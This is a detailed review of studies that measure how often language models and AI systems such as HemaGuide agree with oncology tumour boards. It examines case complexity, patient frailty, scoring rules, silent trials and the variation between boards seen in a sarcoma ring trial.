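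The board discussed 93 of the patients again after surgery, and by then the gap had gone. Subtracting the published figures in the same way gives full agreement in 85% of the older or sicker patients and 80% of the others. Chatziisaak and colleagues point out that the main question before treatment was whether to aim for a cure, and that GPT-4 tended to recommend palliative care for patients who were old or had high ASA scores. After surgery, the choice was mostly between further treatment and follow-up. So largely the same patients were difficult for one decision and no harder than anyone else for the next. (The patients who never had surgery had dropped out by then, which may also have helped.)

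In *Stage II colon cancer*, Birsin, Jeral and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT-5's recommendations with a board's for 179 patients after surgery. The options were observation, a single type of chemotherapy or a stronger combination with oxaliplatin. Agreement was 70.4%, or 91.1% if the only question was whether to give chemotherapy at all. These percentages imply 53 disagreements, of which 37 concerned only the strength of the chemotherapy. Here too, agreement was lower in patients aged 70 or over. It was also lower in those with an ECOG score of 2 and in those with several risk factors for recurrence.

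Every patient in that cohort had stage II disease, so differences in stage cannot explain the fall in agreement. Age and performance status are harder to separate, since older patients tend to have worse ECOG scores. Chemotherapy is also often optional at this stage, so a board can give more weight to the patient's age and health.

In the two studies, the models differed from the boards in opposite directions, though these differences may not have been errors. GPT-4 tended to recommend non-curative treatment for older Swiss patients when the board still aimed for a cure. In the study by Birsin and colleagues, the disagreements arose mainly because ChatGPT-5 recommended more intensive treatment than the board did.

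Agreement does not always fall in frail patients. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, published in May 2026, compares two models' recommendations with board decisions for 300 consecutive patients at a hospital in Ankara. Gemini 2.5 could consult the text of an American guideline, while MedGemma 27B, a smaller medical model, had only the case. Gemini fully agreed with the board on 81.7% of patients, and its agreement did not differ significantly by age, comorbidity or ECOG score. MedGemma agreed on 57.0% or 62.3%, depending on the temperature setting, and at both settings it agreed less often for patients with an ECOG score of 2 or more.

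Both models were tested on the same patients, with the same board and graders, so the effect of frailty on agreement depends on the model. However, fewer than 60 of the patients had an ECOG score of 2 or more, so a modest fall in agreement for Gemini could have gone undetected. Also, 72% of the cases concerned treatment after surgery, a stage where age made no difference in the Swiss study either.

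### Stage, recurrence and the treatments on offer

Several cohorts show lower agreement in advanced cancer. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of ChatGPT Responses to Breast Cancer Tumor Board Patients* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's answers on 362 consecutive cases from an international webinar series with those of a panel of well-known specialists. Only 46% of the answers fully matched. Agreement was lower in stage IV than in stages 0 to III, and also lower when the case depended on molecular markers, genetic testing or antibody–drug conjugates, which are newer drugs that carry chemotherapy to tumour cells.

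Many of GPT-4's answers left out details without being wrong, so the 46% partly reflects how complete an answer had to be. The panel was also not a hospital board, and the cases doctors bring to a webinar may be harder or more instructive than those in an ordinary weekly meeting. Asoglu and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5 with gynaecological boards and found much the same weaknesses in advanced disease, genetic testing and newer drugs. They also found problems with fertility-preserving treatment, where the model was often too cautious or missed reasons the treatment would be unsafe.

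In the Ankara cohort, Gemini's agreement with the board fell in stage IV and, more clearly, in patients whose cancer had come back. MedGemma's agreement also fell after recurrence, but it was higher in stage III than in stage II. MedGemma may have done better in stage III because it leaned towards chemotherapy, which is standard after surgery for stage III colon cancer and often unnecessary in stage II. At the lower temperature, it matched the board for 93% of patients for whom the board wanted chemotherapy before or after surgery, 39% of those for whom it wanted surveillance and 11% of those for whom it wanted surgery or another procedure.

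*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 107 consecutive cases of cancer of the pancreas, bile ducts and neighbouring structures at a South Korean hospital. On the first attempt, GPT-4o agreed with the board in 72.9% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 68.2%, Gemini 3 Pro in 67.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.6%. But here too the board favoured one option, recommending chemotherapy as the first step for 77 of the 107 patients. A program that always answered "chemotherapy" would therefore have agreed with the board in 72.0% of cases, one case fewer than GPT-4o and more than the other three models.

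The models did not always give that answer, and their mistakes were not spread evenly. All four disagreed with the board in 17 cases. Jo and colleagues asked three surgeons to judge from the scans whether each tumour was removable. Of the 17 cases, nine were among the 41 tumours judged borderline, eight were among the 35 judged removable, and none were among the 31 judged unremovable. By this measure, the most locally advanced tumours were the easiest for the models, presumably because surgery was no longer an option. Metastatic disease was similarly easy in the pancreatic cohort of Liu and colleagues.

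Cases in which all four models disagreed with the board were more common among patients whose cancer had come back or who were already on treatment. After adjustment for tumour site and the board's confidence, the odds were about five times those of newly diagnosed patients. Earlier treatment may make a case harder, but some of the association could come from the different mix of treatments. The board recommended surgery for 43% of these patients and only 16% of the newly diagnosed ones, and all four models were worse at recognising candidates for surgery than for chemotherapy.

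The South Korean board also recorded its confidence in each decision, which is unusual. The odds that all four models disagreed with the board's decision were about ten times as high when its confidence was low as when its confidence was high. Only seven patients were in the low-confidence group, and the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 69, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The direction makes sense, since the board might have decided these cases differently on another day.

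Pancreatic tumours were a third predictor of disagreement in that cohort, but in another study a model handled them comparatively well. In November 2026, *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* reported results for GPT-5.4 Thinking on 30 patients who had already had surgery. The model fully followed the German guideline for eight of ten patients with pancreatic cancer, eight of ten with stomach cancer and five of ten with colorectal cancer. After an operation for pancreatic cancer, the guideline advises chemotherapy for most patients. The South Korean board often faced the earlier and harder question of whether to operate.

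The model followed the guideline for all ten patients in stage I, five of ten in stage II, six of eight in stage III and neither of the two in stage IV. Adherence did not fall steadily with stage, and the dip at stage II may reflect the optional chemotherapy for stage II bowel cancer. The researchers tested 13 characteristics and found a significant association only for stage. If none of the 13 were associated with adherence, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about 7%, assuming the tests were independent. These figures measure the model's agreement with the guideline rather than with the board, which fully followed the guideline for only 21 of the 30 patients.

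A study can also include few hard decisions because of its mix of treatments. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 151 newly diagnosed patients in Tuzla, Bosnia and Herzegovina. Four oncologists rated each answer's agreement with the board's decision from 1 to 4. Ratings of 1 or 2 made up 5.6% of the total for ChatGPT-4o, 6.5% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking, 19.0% for Gemini and 20.7% for DeepSeek. The models seemed to differ most when a patient might need drug treatment.

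But the board had recommended surgery alone for 102 of the patients, and 69 had only one realistic option. Only 11 had an ECOG score of 2 or more, and the researchers excluded anyone with recurrent melanoma. They describe their subgroup findings as hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

The melanoma study addressed one of the problems that affected Watson. Babic and colleagues gave each model the guidelines from the year of the patient's diagnosis, so that a decision from 2020 would not be compared with advice to use drugs approved in 2024. A model may still draw on later knowledge from its training, but this is much fairer than asking for current advice. The effect of local practice on the ratings was harder to remove. Oncologists from hospitals with little access to immunotherapy tended to give lower marks for practicality when a model recommended it, even though they were rating the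 same answers as their colleagues.

### The complexity gradient

Konzmann and colleagues reviewed 31 studies covering 3,845 patients and described a "complexity gradient", in which language models seem to do worse as decisions become more complex. Agreement was highest for common cancers with detailed guidelines. GPT-4o reached 93.9% in one breast cancer study, and a prostate cancer study reported 93%. Agreement was 76% in a study of chest tumours and 72% in one of cancer of the larynx. For sarcoma, a rare and varied group of cancers, it ranged from 20% to 60%.

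This reading is reasonable, but each figure comes from a different study with its own model, instructions, patients and scoring rule. Agreement in breast cancer alone ranged from 16% to 94%, which is probably a wider range than the gap between the averages of any two cancers. The low results came mainly from older models. Scoring can matter nearly as much. In the Munich study by Aghamaliyev and colleagues, the stricter of the two scoring rules lowered agreement by 18 percentage points, about the size of the gap between the prostate and chest tumour studies.

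Suppose that a breast cancer study reports 87% agreement and a sarcoma study 75%. The AI might agree with boards on 90% of simple cases and 60% of complex ones, whatever the cancer, with complex cases making up a tenth of the breast cancer study and half of the sarcoma study. Alternatively, complexity might make no difference, and the sarcoma rate could be lower because only the sarcoma researchers required the drugs to match. Both explanations fit the reported percentages, and more studies of the same kind would not show which is right.

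Patient selection adds to the problem. Konzmann and colleagues found that agreement was higher in studies that had chosen simpler cases, such as untreated early tumours, and that fewer than half of the studies included a realistic range of patients. This is consistent with a real fall in agreement as cases become more complex. It also means that the high figures for common cancers may be a poor guide to agreement in harder patients with those cancers. Ranking cases by cancer type would count a frail woman with breast cancer and kidney failure as easy and a fit man with a small, easily removed sarcoma as hard.

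The reviewers acknowledge most of this. They call the gradient an observational trend and ask for studies that deliberately vary complexity while holding everything else fixed. In their conclusion, though, they go further and describe a "capability ceiling" set by the complexity of the case.

The comparisons within single cohorts support a narrower claim. In most of them, agreement fell for some group of patients, but not always the same group. It fell with age in the Swiss patients before surgery and in the patients with stage II colon cancer, but not significantly for either model in Ankara. It fell after recurrence in both Ankara and South Korea. Agreement was lower for patients with metastases in the breast cancer webinars, but higher for unresectable tumours in South Korea than for the rest. A single scale from simple to complex does not describe these results well. The decision the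 board faced and the number of acceptable answers seem to matter at least as much as how ill the patient was.

### What the board's minutes leave out

Comparing an AI system with past decisions does not show which was right when they differed. Chatziisaak and colleagues partly addressed this by checking the 17 pre-treatment disagreements against the German guideline, and found that the board had followed it in 16. That is a poor result for GPT-4, which the researchers had explicitly asked for the guideline's treatment. But the Swiss board bases its decisions on the same guideline, so it was likely to do well on this test.

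Asking experts to judge the AI's answers can reintroduce the board's opinion. In the Ankara study, two senior members of the same board rated whether each recommendation was safe, without knowing which model had produced it. They rated 251 of Gemini's 300 recommendations as safe and 245 as fully concordant with the board. If they considered every fully concordant answer safe, they found only six safe answers among the other 55. Nearly all of Gemini's departures from the board may have been risky, or the raters, who had helped to set the board's policy, may have seen departing from it as a risk. Distinguishing between these explanations would require outside experts or data on the patients' outcomes.

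The board also usually had more information than the AI. Jo and colleagues used documents written before the meeting, so the decision could not influence the case summary. They gave the models the patient's age and sex, scan and laboratory results, and pathology reports where available. Their list of inputs does not include performance status or other illnesses, although both matter in judging whether a patient can survive major pancreatic surgery. The models received descriptions of the scans, while the board's radiologists and surgeons could look at the images.

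Other studies gave the AI more information, but still left gaps. In the German study of 30 patients, the records mentioned comorbidities for only nine. The Swiss researchers gave GPT-4 the ASA score but no measure of frailty, and the Ankara researchers did not consistently have either. When an AI disagrees with a board about frail patients in these studies, it may have misjudged their frailty or may not have been given any information about it.

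These studies often leave out patients with seriously incomplete records. The melanoma researchers excluded them, and those in Ankara required enough information for the models to make a recommendation. This removes many of the cases that are complex because data are missing, so the studies cannot show whether a model would ask for the right test in those cases. In the South Korean study, the models could choose further evaluation, but the board had done so for only two of the 107 patients.

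Board minutes often record a decision without the reason for it. Suppose a board chose observation for a woman of 76 with stage II colon cancer, and a model given her age, stage and pathology report recommends chemotherapy with oxaliplatin. She may have told her surgeon that she would refuse chemotherapy. She may have nerve damage from diabetes, which oxaliplatin could make worse. Or the board may have had only the information given to the model, and decided that the likely benefit at her age was too small. The board and the model disagree about the same facts only in the last case, but a study based on the minutes would count all three as the same disagreement.

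## Comparisons run alongside live boards

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with old minutes by testing an AI system on cases that the board has yet to discuss. They give the system the documents prepared for the meeting, save its recommendation and later compare it with the board's decision. The test is called a silent trial if nobody uses the AI's output in the patients' care. Few studies compare recommendations with upcoming board decisions in this way, and a systematic review, *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* (2026), concludes that robust prospective comparisons are still needed.

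In a live comparison, the board and the AI make their recommendations at about the same time, so the board's decisions can't be years out of date, as some were in the first Watson comparison. The AI can still be working from outdated knowledge. In Siena, Italy, Tini and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 with training data up to October 2023 on questions about patients seen as late as May 2025.

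The case summary is also more trustworthy if someone wrote it before the meeting. A doctor who summarises an old case may already know that the board chose surgery and unintentionally include only the facts that favoured it. If researchers record the AI's answer before the board meets, they can't keep rewording their instructions until it matches the board's decision.

Live studies can also take every case in order, including those with frail patients or missing reports. The mix is realistic only if researchers keep such cases in the analysis, which they do not always do.

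### Agreement by type of decision in Hyderabad

In a blinded study published in 2026, ChatGPT and a tumour board at the Basavatarakam Indo-American Cancer Hospital in Hyderabad, India, assessed the same 106 cases in parallel, across 21 tumour sites. The investigators gave each case 2 points for full agreement on the main clinical question, 1 for partial agreement and 0 for none, according to *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, a news report in the European Society for Medical Oncology's ESMO Daily Reporter.

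The board and ChatGPT fully agreed in 54.7% of cases, partly agreed in 33% and disagreed in 12.3%. The mean score was 1.42 out of 2, or 71%, which counts each partial agreement as half. Agreement would be 55% if partial agreements counted as failures and 88% if they counted as successes.

The score depended on the type of decision:

| Decision | Mean score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Treatment intent (curative or palliative) | 1.74 |
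| Radiotherapy | 1.68 |
| Surgery | 1.55 |
| Drug treatment | 1.40 |
| Diagnostic tests | 1.39 |

ESMO Daily Reporter attributes the lower scores for drugs and diagnostics to the greater complexity of those decisions and their dependence on context. That may be right, but these decisions also leave more room for partial agreement than the choice of whether to aim for a cure, since two plans can share one drug and differ in another.

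The published figures support this second explanation. Full agreement on treatment intent was 84.6%, and the mean score of 1.74 implies about 5% partial agreement and 11% outright disagreement. ChatGPT and the board therefore disagreed outright on intent almost as often as on the main clinical questions overall. Intent scored higher mainly because partial agreement was less common. The disagreements on intent were also potentially the most serious, since a patient treated palliatively may lose a chance of cure.

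In the 35 cases where the AI and the board partly agreed, the assessors preferred the AI's version in 21 and the board's in 14. The news report gives these figures as 19.8% and 13.2%, which are shares of all 106 cases. If neither side were better, a split at least this uneven would still occur about three times in ten. The result is a reason not to treat every departure from the board as an AI error, but it is weak evidence that the AI's plans were better.

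The Hyderabad results also combine answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5, and include only about five cases per tumour site. They show that agreement varies with the question the board has to answer, but not whether it falls in patients who are frail or have already had many treatments.

### The most complex brain tumours in Siena

Tini and colleagues compared cases of different complexity and found the highest agreement in the most complex group. They used 101 consecutive cases from a brain tumour board between May 2024 and May 2025. For each patient, they gave GPT-4 a short summary with the age, sex, performance status, tumour type, earlier treatments and scan findings, and asked whether it would give radiotherapy and, if so, to which area and at what dose. The model answered once and received no further information.

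The researchers defined three levels of complexity in advance. Low-complexity cases had a clear guideline. Intermediate cases had no explicit guideline but had some evidence or partial agreement among experts. High-complexity cases had no relevant guideline, and the evidence was limited or conflicting. Complexity therefore depended on the available guidance and evidence, so a frail patient with a well-studied tumour could count as a low-complexity case.

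The published percentages imply the following counts:

| Complexity | Cases | Analysed | Compared with | Agreement | Only GPT-4 recommended radiotherapy | Only the comparator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 61 | 60 | Guideline | 46 (76.7%) | 0 | 14 |
| Intermediate | 26 | 24 | Board | 17 (70.8%) | 6 | 1 |
| High | 14 | 11 | Board | 10 (90.9%) | 1 | 0 |

The 90.9% comes from 11 patients. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 99.8%, so the true rate could easily be lower than in either of the other groups. If agreement were the same in the intermediate and high groups, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance nearly four times in ten.

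Three high-complexity cases are also missing from the analysis, although Tini and colleagues say they excluded nobody. If those cases were included, agreement would be anywhere from 71% to 93%, and the lower figure is about the same as in the intermediate group. Tini and colleagues warn that the group's small size may have inflated the result.

Still, GPT-4 matched the board in ten of these 11 cases, more than it would have by always giving the same answer. The board recommended radiotherapy for five of the patients and not for the other six, so never recommending it would have matched the board six times. GPT-4 did less well by this test in the other groups. Never recommending radiotherapy would have matched the board in 17 of the 24 intermediate cases, the same number as GPT-4. Always recommending it would have matched the guideline in 52 of the 60 low-complexity cases, six more than GPT-4.

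Agreement was also measured on an easier question than the one the board had to decide, since it required only that GPT-4 and the board both said yes or both said no to radiotherapy. In 45 cases where GPT-4 and the human experts both recommended it, they chose the same area to irradiate in 30. GPT-4's dose was acceptable in 36 of the 44 cases where the researchers could judge it. If the 15 cases with a different target area counted as disagreements, overall agreement with the board would fall from 76% to about 61%. When no guideline covers a case, the target and dose may be the hardest part of the decision.

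The biggest problem in comparing the three groups is that GPT-4 was judged against a different standard in the low-complexity cases. Its 76.7% there is agreement with the guideline, which the Siena board itself often did not follow. Its agreement with the board can be roughly estimated from the other results. GPT-4 disagreed with the board 24 times in total, including eight times in the intermediate and high-complexity cases analysed. The other 16 disagreements must have been in low-complexity cases or in the five harder cases missing from the analysis, so agreement with the board in the low-complexity group was probably between 73% and 82%. Agreement is still higher in the high-complexity group, but that group's confidence interval includes the whole range.

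When the same patients were grouped by tumour type, with the board always as the comparator, agreement was 82% for glioblastoma and other high-grade gliomas, where the reasons for giving radiotherapy are well established. It was about 70% for meningiomas, low-grade gliomas and rare tumours, which involve more individual judgement. This analysis was exploratory and the differences are modest, but they make it hard to conclude from the Siena study that AI agrees with boards more often when guidelines give no clear answer.

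#### Overtreatment, undertreatment and the specialist

Tini and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 tended to undertreat in straightforward cases and overtreat in ambiguous ones. The change of comparator probably explains much of this pattern too. GPT-4 recommended radiotherapy against the board's decision 18 times, but only seven of these were among the intermediate and high-complexity cases analysed. Even if it did the same in all five harder cases missing from the analysis, at least six were low-complexity cases. In at most five low-complexity cases did the board choose radiotherapy when GPT-4 did not.

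GPT-4 seems to have recommended more radiotherapy than the board even in simple cases, though less than the guideline did. In one case, it erred towards less treatment, failing to recommend a second course of radiotherapy for an aggressive tumour that had come back.

The study's most useful comparison may be between GPT-4 and a radiation oncologist who was not on the board. The oncologist read the same summaries as GPT-4, without knowing what the board or the model had recommended, and agreed with the board in 90% of cases. GPT-4 agreed with the board in 76%, and the difference was statistically significant.

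Because the specialist and the model had the same text, missing information cannot easily explain the gap between them. An experienced doctor could usually predict the board's decision from the summary alone. But the specialist may have shared some of the board's training or local habits, and another specialist might have agreed less often. The paper gives the 90% only for all cases together, so it is unclear whether the most complex cases were also easier for a human to match than for the model.

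### Smaller live comparisons

The pancreatic cancer study by Gehrisch and colleagues, also prospective, suggests that a model can match the board's recommendation more easily when disease is advanced. Among patients with a recorded stage, 10 of the 26 whose recommendations matched had metastases, compared with one of the 12 whose recommendations did not. This fits past pancreatic cases, in which agreement was highest once surgery was no longer an option.

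The researchers then gave 41 abstracts from leading journals to GPT-4 and asked again, but this resolved none of the 12 disagreements. The reasons they presumed for the disagreements suggest why. They thought GPT-4 had not accounted for the clinical complexity in three cases. In another three, the referral to the board was incomplete, and general literature would not supply a patient's missing scan result.

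*Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* covers 100 patients whose cases went to a board between November 2024 and January 2025. Most disagreements with ChatGPT-4.0 arose where the board had to tailor its decision to the individual. The paper's main result is 76.4% agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.764. Kappa corrects for chance, so the two figures should differ here. If the kappa is right, the reported mix of treatments implies raw agreement of about 84%, so one of the two reported figures may be a copying error.

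### HemaGuide

General chatbots like those in Siena and Hyderabad are given a summary and answer in one step. HemaGuide, a system for blood cancers from Heidelberg, Germany, breaks the task into several steps and looks up different information for different patients. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of HemaGuide on past cases, on live cases and with doctors.

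HemaGuide starts with the Word document that doctors prepare for the board. A language model extracts the diagnosis, history, earlier treatments and other details into a structured record with nine sections, plus any genetic results. The system then restates the question for the board more fully, classifies the case, for example as a new diagnosis or a relapse, and sends it down one of three routes.

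The first route, guideline mode, is for cases that standard treatment rules cover. The model receives a flowchart for that cancer, based mainly on European guidelines and the hospital's own procedures, and has to list the branches it followed. For one patient in the live test with suspected Hodgkin lymphoma, HemaGuide used the flowchart to recommend a six-drug combination, with PET scans to determine the number of cycles. The board made the same recommendation the next day.

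HemaGuide handles unusual cases without genetic data in what the paper calls advanced mode. It searches more than 2,000 earlier discussions at the Heidelberg boards for patients with similar histories. To compare histories, it converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A language model then ranks the closest matches by their earlier treatments. HemaGuide also searches for published trials and conference abstracts, and combines all of this with the patient's record and the flowchart.

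For cases with genetic results, molecular mode scores each mutation against 12 published criteria and adds up the points. A mutation with 6 to 9 points is probably driving the cancer, and one with 10 or more is considered a driver. Only these mutations trigger a search for matching treatments. In a separate test on 70 mutations of one common type, HemaGuide put 56 in the same category as the reference and never classed a cancer-driving mutation as harmless.

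In each mode, the final step writes a recommendation and explains it. Doctors can check which flowchart, past cases or papers the system used. If the system finds nothing similar enough, the language model answers without retrieved material, and HemaGuide displays a notice that it had no supporting evidence. The researchers chose the similarity cut-off by experiment but have not systematically tested how the system behaves when its confidence is low.

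In a patient with plasma cell leukaemia who had already had several treatments, HemaGuide found a BRAF mutation called N581I, scored it at 9 points and retrieved a trial of drugs that block the BRAF pathway. Its recommendation matched the board's, but the trial had enrolled people with a different BRAF mutation, V600E. Because the source was visible, a doctor could ask whether the trial's results applied to this patient, which can't be judged from the match with the board.

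#### The benchmark and the ablation

Zoller and colleagues first tested HemaGuide on 45 cases, 15 each of leukaemia, lymphoma and plasma cell disorders such as myeloma. They describe all 45 as highly complex, but 12 to 15 were new diagnoses, which they elsewhere call standard first-line decisions. The others had relapsed, had not responded to treatment or involved genetic results. To protect privacy, they had rebuilt each case with altered dates and invented genetic findings but kept the clinical problem the same.

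Four resident physicians rated the recommendations without knowing which system had produced each one. The final version of HemaGuide used gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model that hospitals can run on their own computers. HemaGuide's median number of correct recommendations was between 11.5 and 12.75 out of 15, depending on the type of cancer. The same model's median without HemaGuide was between 3.5 and 7.5.

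The researchers looked for the source of the improvement with an ablation study, which compares versions of a system with different parts switched on. They tested 11 versions on 15 of the 45 cases, five for each route. Two haematologists scored each answer out of 10, with up to 4 points for the drugs, 2 for the aim of treatment, and 4 for adapting the dose and risks to the patient. A score of at least 8 counted as agreement with the board.

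The complete system reached 8 in 13 of the 15 cases, and the plain model reached it in none. The flowcharts alone were enough for all five guideline cases but for only one of the five sent to advanced mode. Adding similar past cases, literature and the fuller statement of the question raised the advanced-mode count to four. The five molecular cases needed the tools for interpreting mutations, and the system matched the board in all of them when it had those tools.

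This is some of the clearest evidence that what a model needs depends on the kind of case. But each group had only five patients, so each patient accounts for 20 percentage points. The plain model's 0% also partly reflects the scoring rule. An answer with the right drugs and aim would get 6 points and fail if it left out dose adaptation. On the larger benchmark, where a rating of 4 out of 5 was enough, the same model gave a fair number of correct answers.

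The past cases create another difficulty because they come from Heidelberg, the same hospital whose decisions were used to score HemaGuide. The researchers removed every document about the patient being tested, so HemaGuide could not look up the decision, but it could still draw on what Heidelberg usually does for similar patients. In a case with little evidence, copying local habits would raise agreement with the local board whether or not those habits were best for the patient.

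#### Munich and the silent trial

A test at another hospital can show whether HemaGuide merely reproduces the Heidelberg board's preferences. Zoller and colleagues ran the unmodified system on 555 cases from Munich University Hospital, covering 47 diagnoses, and it agreed with the board in 454 (81.8%). Agreement was 90.9% for plasma cell disorders, 84.6% for leukaemias, 79.2% for lymphomas and 75% (15 of 20 patients) for non-cancerous blood conditions. These results make it unlikely that the system depends heavily on one board's preferences. But Heidelberg and Munich are both German university hospitals with access to much the same drugs, so the results may not carry over to a hospital with fewer treatments.

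The Munich test used past decisions, but the researchers also ran a one-month silent trial in Heidelberg. HemaGuide processed each patient's document the day before the meeting, and the board decided without seeing its recommendation. HemaGuide and the board agreed in 53 of 64 cases (82.8%, 95% confidence interval roughly 71% to 91%). Agreement was similar for lymphomas (31 of 38), plasma cell disorders (14 of 17) and leukaemias (8 of 9). The trial's reported kappa of 0.795 measures agreement between the two people who scored the answers, not between HemaGuide and the board.

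The paper calls these 64 cases "consecutive, unselected", but the researchers started with 92 consecutive cases and excluded 28. They left out cases with too little diagnostic information, cases that mainly involved showing scans, and cases where the board only recommended enrolment in a clinical trial. Some of these exclusions are sensible, since there may have been no treatment recommendation to compare. But missing information is one of the main ways a case can be complex, and a system in daily use would have to deal with it. Depending on the results for the excluded cases, agreement across all 92 could have been anywhere from 58% to 88%.

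The Munich comparison also excluded 87 cases because diagnostic information was missing. If HemaGuide had failed on all of them, agreement would have been 71% instead of 82%. A fairer trial might give the system credit for identifying and requesting missing information, as a board would.

Zoller and colleagues report the Munich and silent-trial results by disease, not by whether the patient was newly diagnosed or had relapsed. Overall agreement was high for an often difficult group of cancers, but the results don't show whether it fell in patients who had already had several treatments. The ablation suggests that the extra information can reduce such a fall, though only five patients went through advanced mode.

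The researchers also sorted the disagreements by type. On average across the three groups of cases, about half were alternative regimens that the guidelines allowed, but in the silent trial only four of the 11 were. The other types included overtreatment, undertreatment, staging errors and missed reasons why a drug would be unsafe. Invented facts or drugs appeared in two of the 664 evaluated cases, both in Munich.

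#### The test with doctors

HemaGuide is meant to help doctors who have no specialist board at hand, so the researchers also tested it with four residents and three senior physicians on 30 complex cases, ten for each disease group. Without help, the residents matched the board in about 60% of cases. With HemaGuide, they matched it almost as often as the senior physicians, and sometimes more often.

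It is unclear whether the residents outperformed seniors in the seniors' own specialties. According to the main text, some of these comparisons involved seniors working within their specialty, but the caption to the results describes cases outside it. This matters because outperforming a lymphoma specialist on lymphoma would be much more impressive than outperforming one on leukaemia.

The residents could also have improved by copying HemaGuide's answers. It matched the board in roughly 80% of cases in the other tests, so a resident who accepted every recommendation would probably have scored above 60%. A better test would measure how often doctors rejected the system's wrong answers and how often they changed correct answers to wrong ones because of it. The researchers acknowledge they have not tested whether HemaGuide helps senior physicians.

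### What happens after the board sees the advice

A silent trial cannot show how advice would affect a board, because nobody acts on the advice. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, the board read advice from two models after making its own decisions. One model named the board's preferred first treatment in only six of the 17 cases, and the other in only seven. The board made only one substantial improvement after reading the advice, adding a follow-up examination for one patient.

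So the board was not persuaded in most of the cases where the AI disagreed with it, which a study that only counts matches would have missed. The one improvement concerned a missing test rather than a choice of drugs. But 17 patients are too few to estimate how often such improvements occur, and the confidence interval for one in 17 runs from near zero to 29%. The members had also committed themselves before they saw the advice, and might have relied on it more, or thought less carefully, if they had read it first.

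A silent trial is also a poor test of an AI that asks for more information. If the AI requests a kidney test before choosing a drug, nobody orders the test, so the researchers can't tell whether the result would have led it to agree with the board. In a working clinic, that request could be the AI's most useful output.

Following the patients cannot settle every disagreement either. In Siena, every patient received the treatment the board had chosen, so doctors could not observe how the same patient would have fared on GPT-4's advice. To find out whether access to an AI system improves care, researchers would need to compare patients whose doctors had it with similar patients whose doctors did not. The HemaGuide team is preparing a clinical trial of the system's effects on quality of care and long-term outcomes, according to the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) announcement *New AI system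 provides treatment recommendations for complex blood cancers*.

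## What happens when several boards judge the same patient

When an AI system disagrees with a tumour board, another board might have disagreed with it too. Most studies compare a system with a single board, so they cannot show how often that would happen. A few research groups have measured it by giving the same cases to several boards. The rate at which those boards agree with each other can be compared with the AI's rate, and it also limits how often any system could agree with a board.

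### Five sarcoma cases and 21 boards

Roohani, Handtke and colleagues (2025), in *The sarcoma ring trial*, sent five anonymised cases of soft tissue sarcoma to the tumour boards of 21 specialist centres, 20 in Germany and one in Austria. The centres included all but one of those that the German Cancer Society had certified for sarcoma. Each board received the same history, scans and pathology results, and handled each case as it would a request for a second opinion. The boards did not know what the others had recommended or what treatment the patient had received.

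None of the tumours had spread. The researchers also specified that every patient had a good performance status, had no limiting comorbidities and wanted maximum treatment, so neither frailty nor the patient's preference can explain why the boards disagreed.

| Case | Different recommendations | Boards giving the commonest | Boards giving the commonest, after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Liposarcoma in the groin | 15 | 3 (14.3%) | 10 (47.6%) |
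| 2. Liposarcoma near the shoulder blade | 9 | 13 (61.9%) | 14 (66.7%) |
| 3. Recurrent liposarcoma at the back of the abdomen | 11 | 7 (33.3%) | 8 (38.1%) |
| 4. Low-grade liposarcoma at the back of the abdomen | 4 | 11 (52.4%) | 11 (52.4%) |
| 5. Rhabdomyosarcoma behind the knee | 18 | 2 (9.5%) | 7 (33.3%) |

In the median case, only 33.3% of the boards gave the most common recommendation. Many of the differences concerned whether to give chemotherapy or radiotherapy before or after surgery, and whether to add regional hyperthermia, which heats the area around the tumour. If both are ignored, as in the last column, the median rises to 47.6%. Even then, the boards disagreed widely. In case 4, 11 boards recommended surgery alone, nine added radiotherapy and one wanted another biopsy. In case 5, one board recommended amputation.

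Within each board, however, the members were almost unanimous. The centres rated the consensus at their own meeting from 1 to 10, and the average was 9.5. It was 9.4 even for case 5, where the 21 boards produced 18 different plans. A board's confidence therefore poorly predicts whether another board would agree. In the South Korean pancreatic cohort, by contrast, low confidence was associated with disagreement between the board and the language models.

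Roohani and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to a lack of evidence, since few trials have compared different orders of treatment. They also suspect that local routine plays a part, which would explain how one board can be sure of a plan that another rejects. Some of the differences may matter little to the patient, but others clearly do. Roohani and colleagues describe a British study in which 12 centres judged 21 sarcomas at the back of the abdomen. In 11 cases, some centres recommended surgery aimed at a cure and others recommended palliative treatment, mostly because they disagreed about whether the tumour could be removed.

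### Four language models on the same five cases

Li, Kalisa and colleagues (2025), in *The imitation game*, gave the five cases to Llama 3.2 Vision, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI o1, all since replaced by newer models. The researchers asked each model about each case 21 times, to mirror the 21 boards, in a new conversation each time. They instructed it to act as a panel of at least five German sarcoma specialists. The models had two or three images per case and an English translation of the text, while the boards had complete scans and the German original.

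The researchers compared each model's most frequent answer with the boards' most common recommendation. Claude matched the boards in three of the five cases, o1 in two, and Llama and DeepSeek in one each. All four matched the boards in case 4, where each model recommended surgery alone every time.

The models also differed in how consistent they were. Claude gave the same recommendation all 21 times in every case. Llama did so in four cases, and in the other it gave its most common answer 13 times. DeepSeek and o1 gave their most common answer only ten times out of 21 in the median case. The researchers set the temperature to zero for every model except o1, whose website did not offer the setting. This should make a model's answers almost identical, but DeepSeek's still varied, possibly because the researchers had to use it through another company's app.

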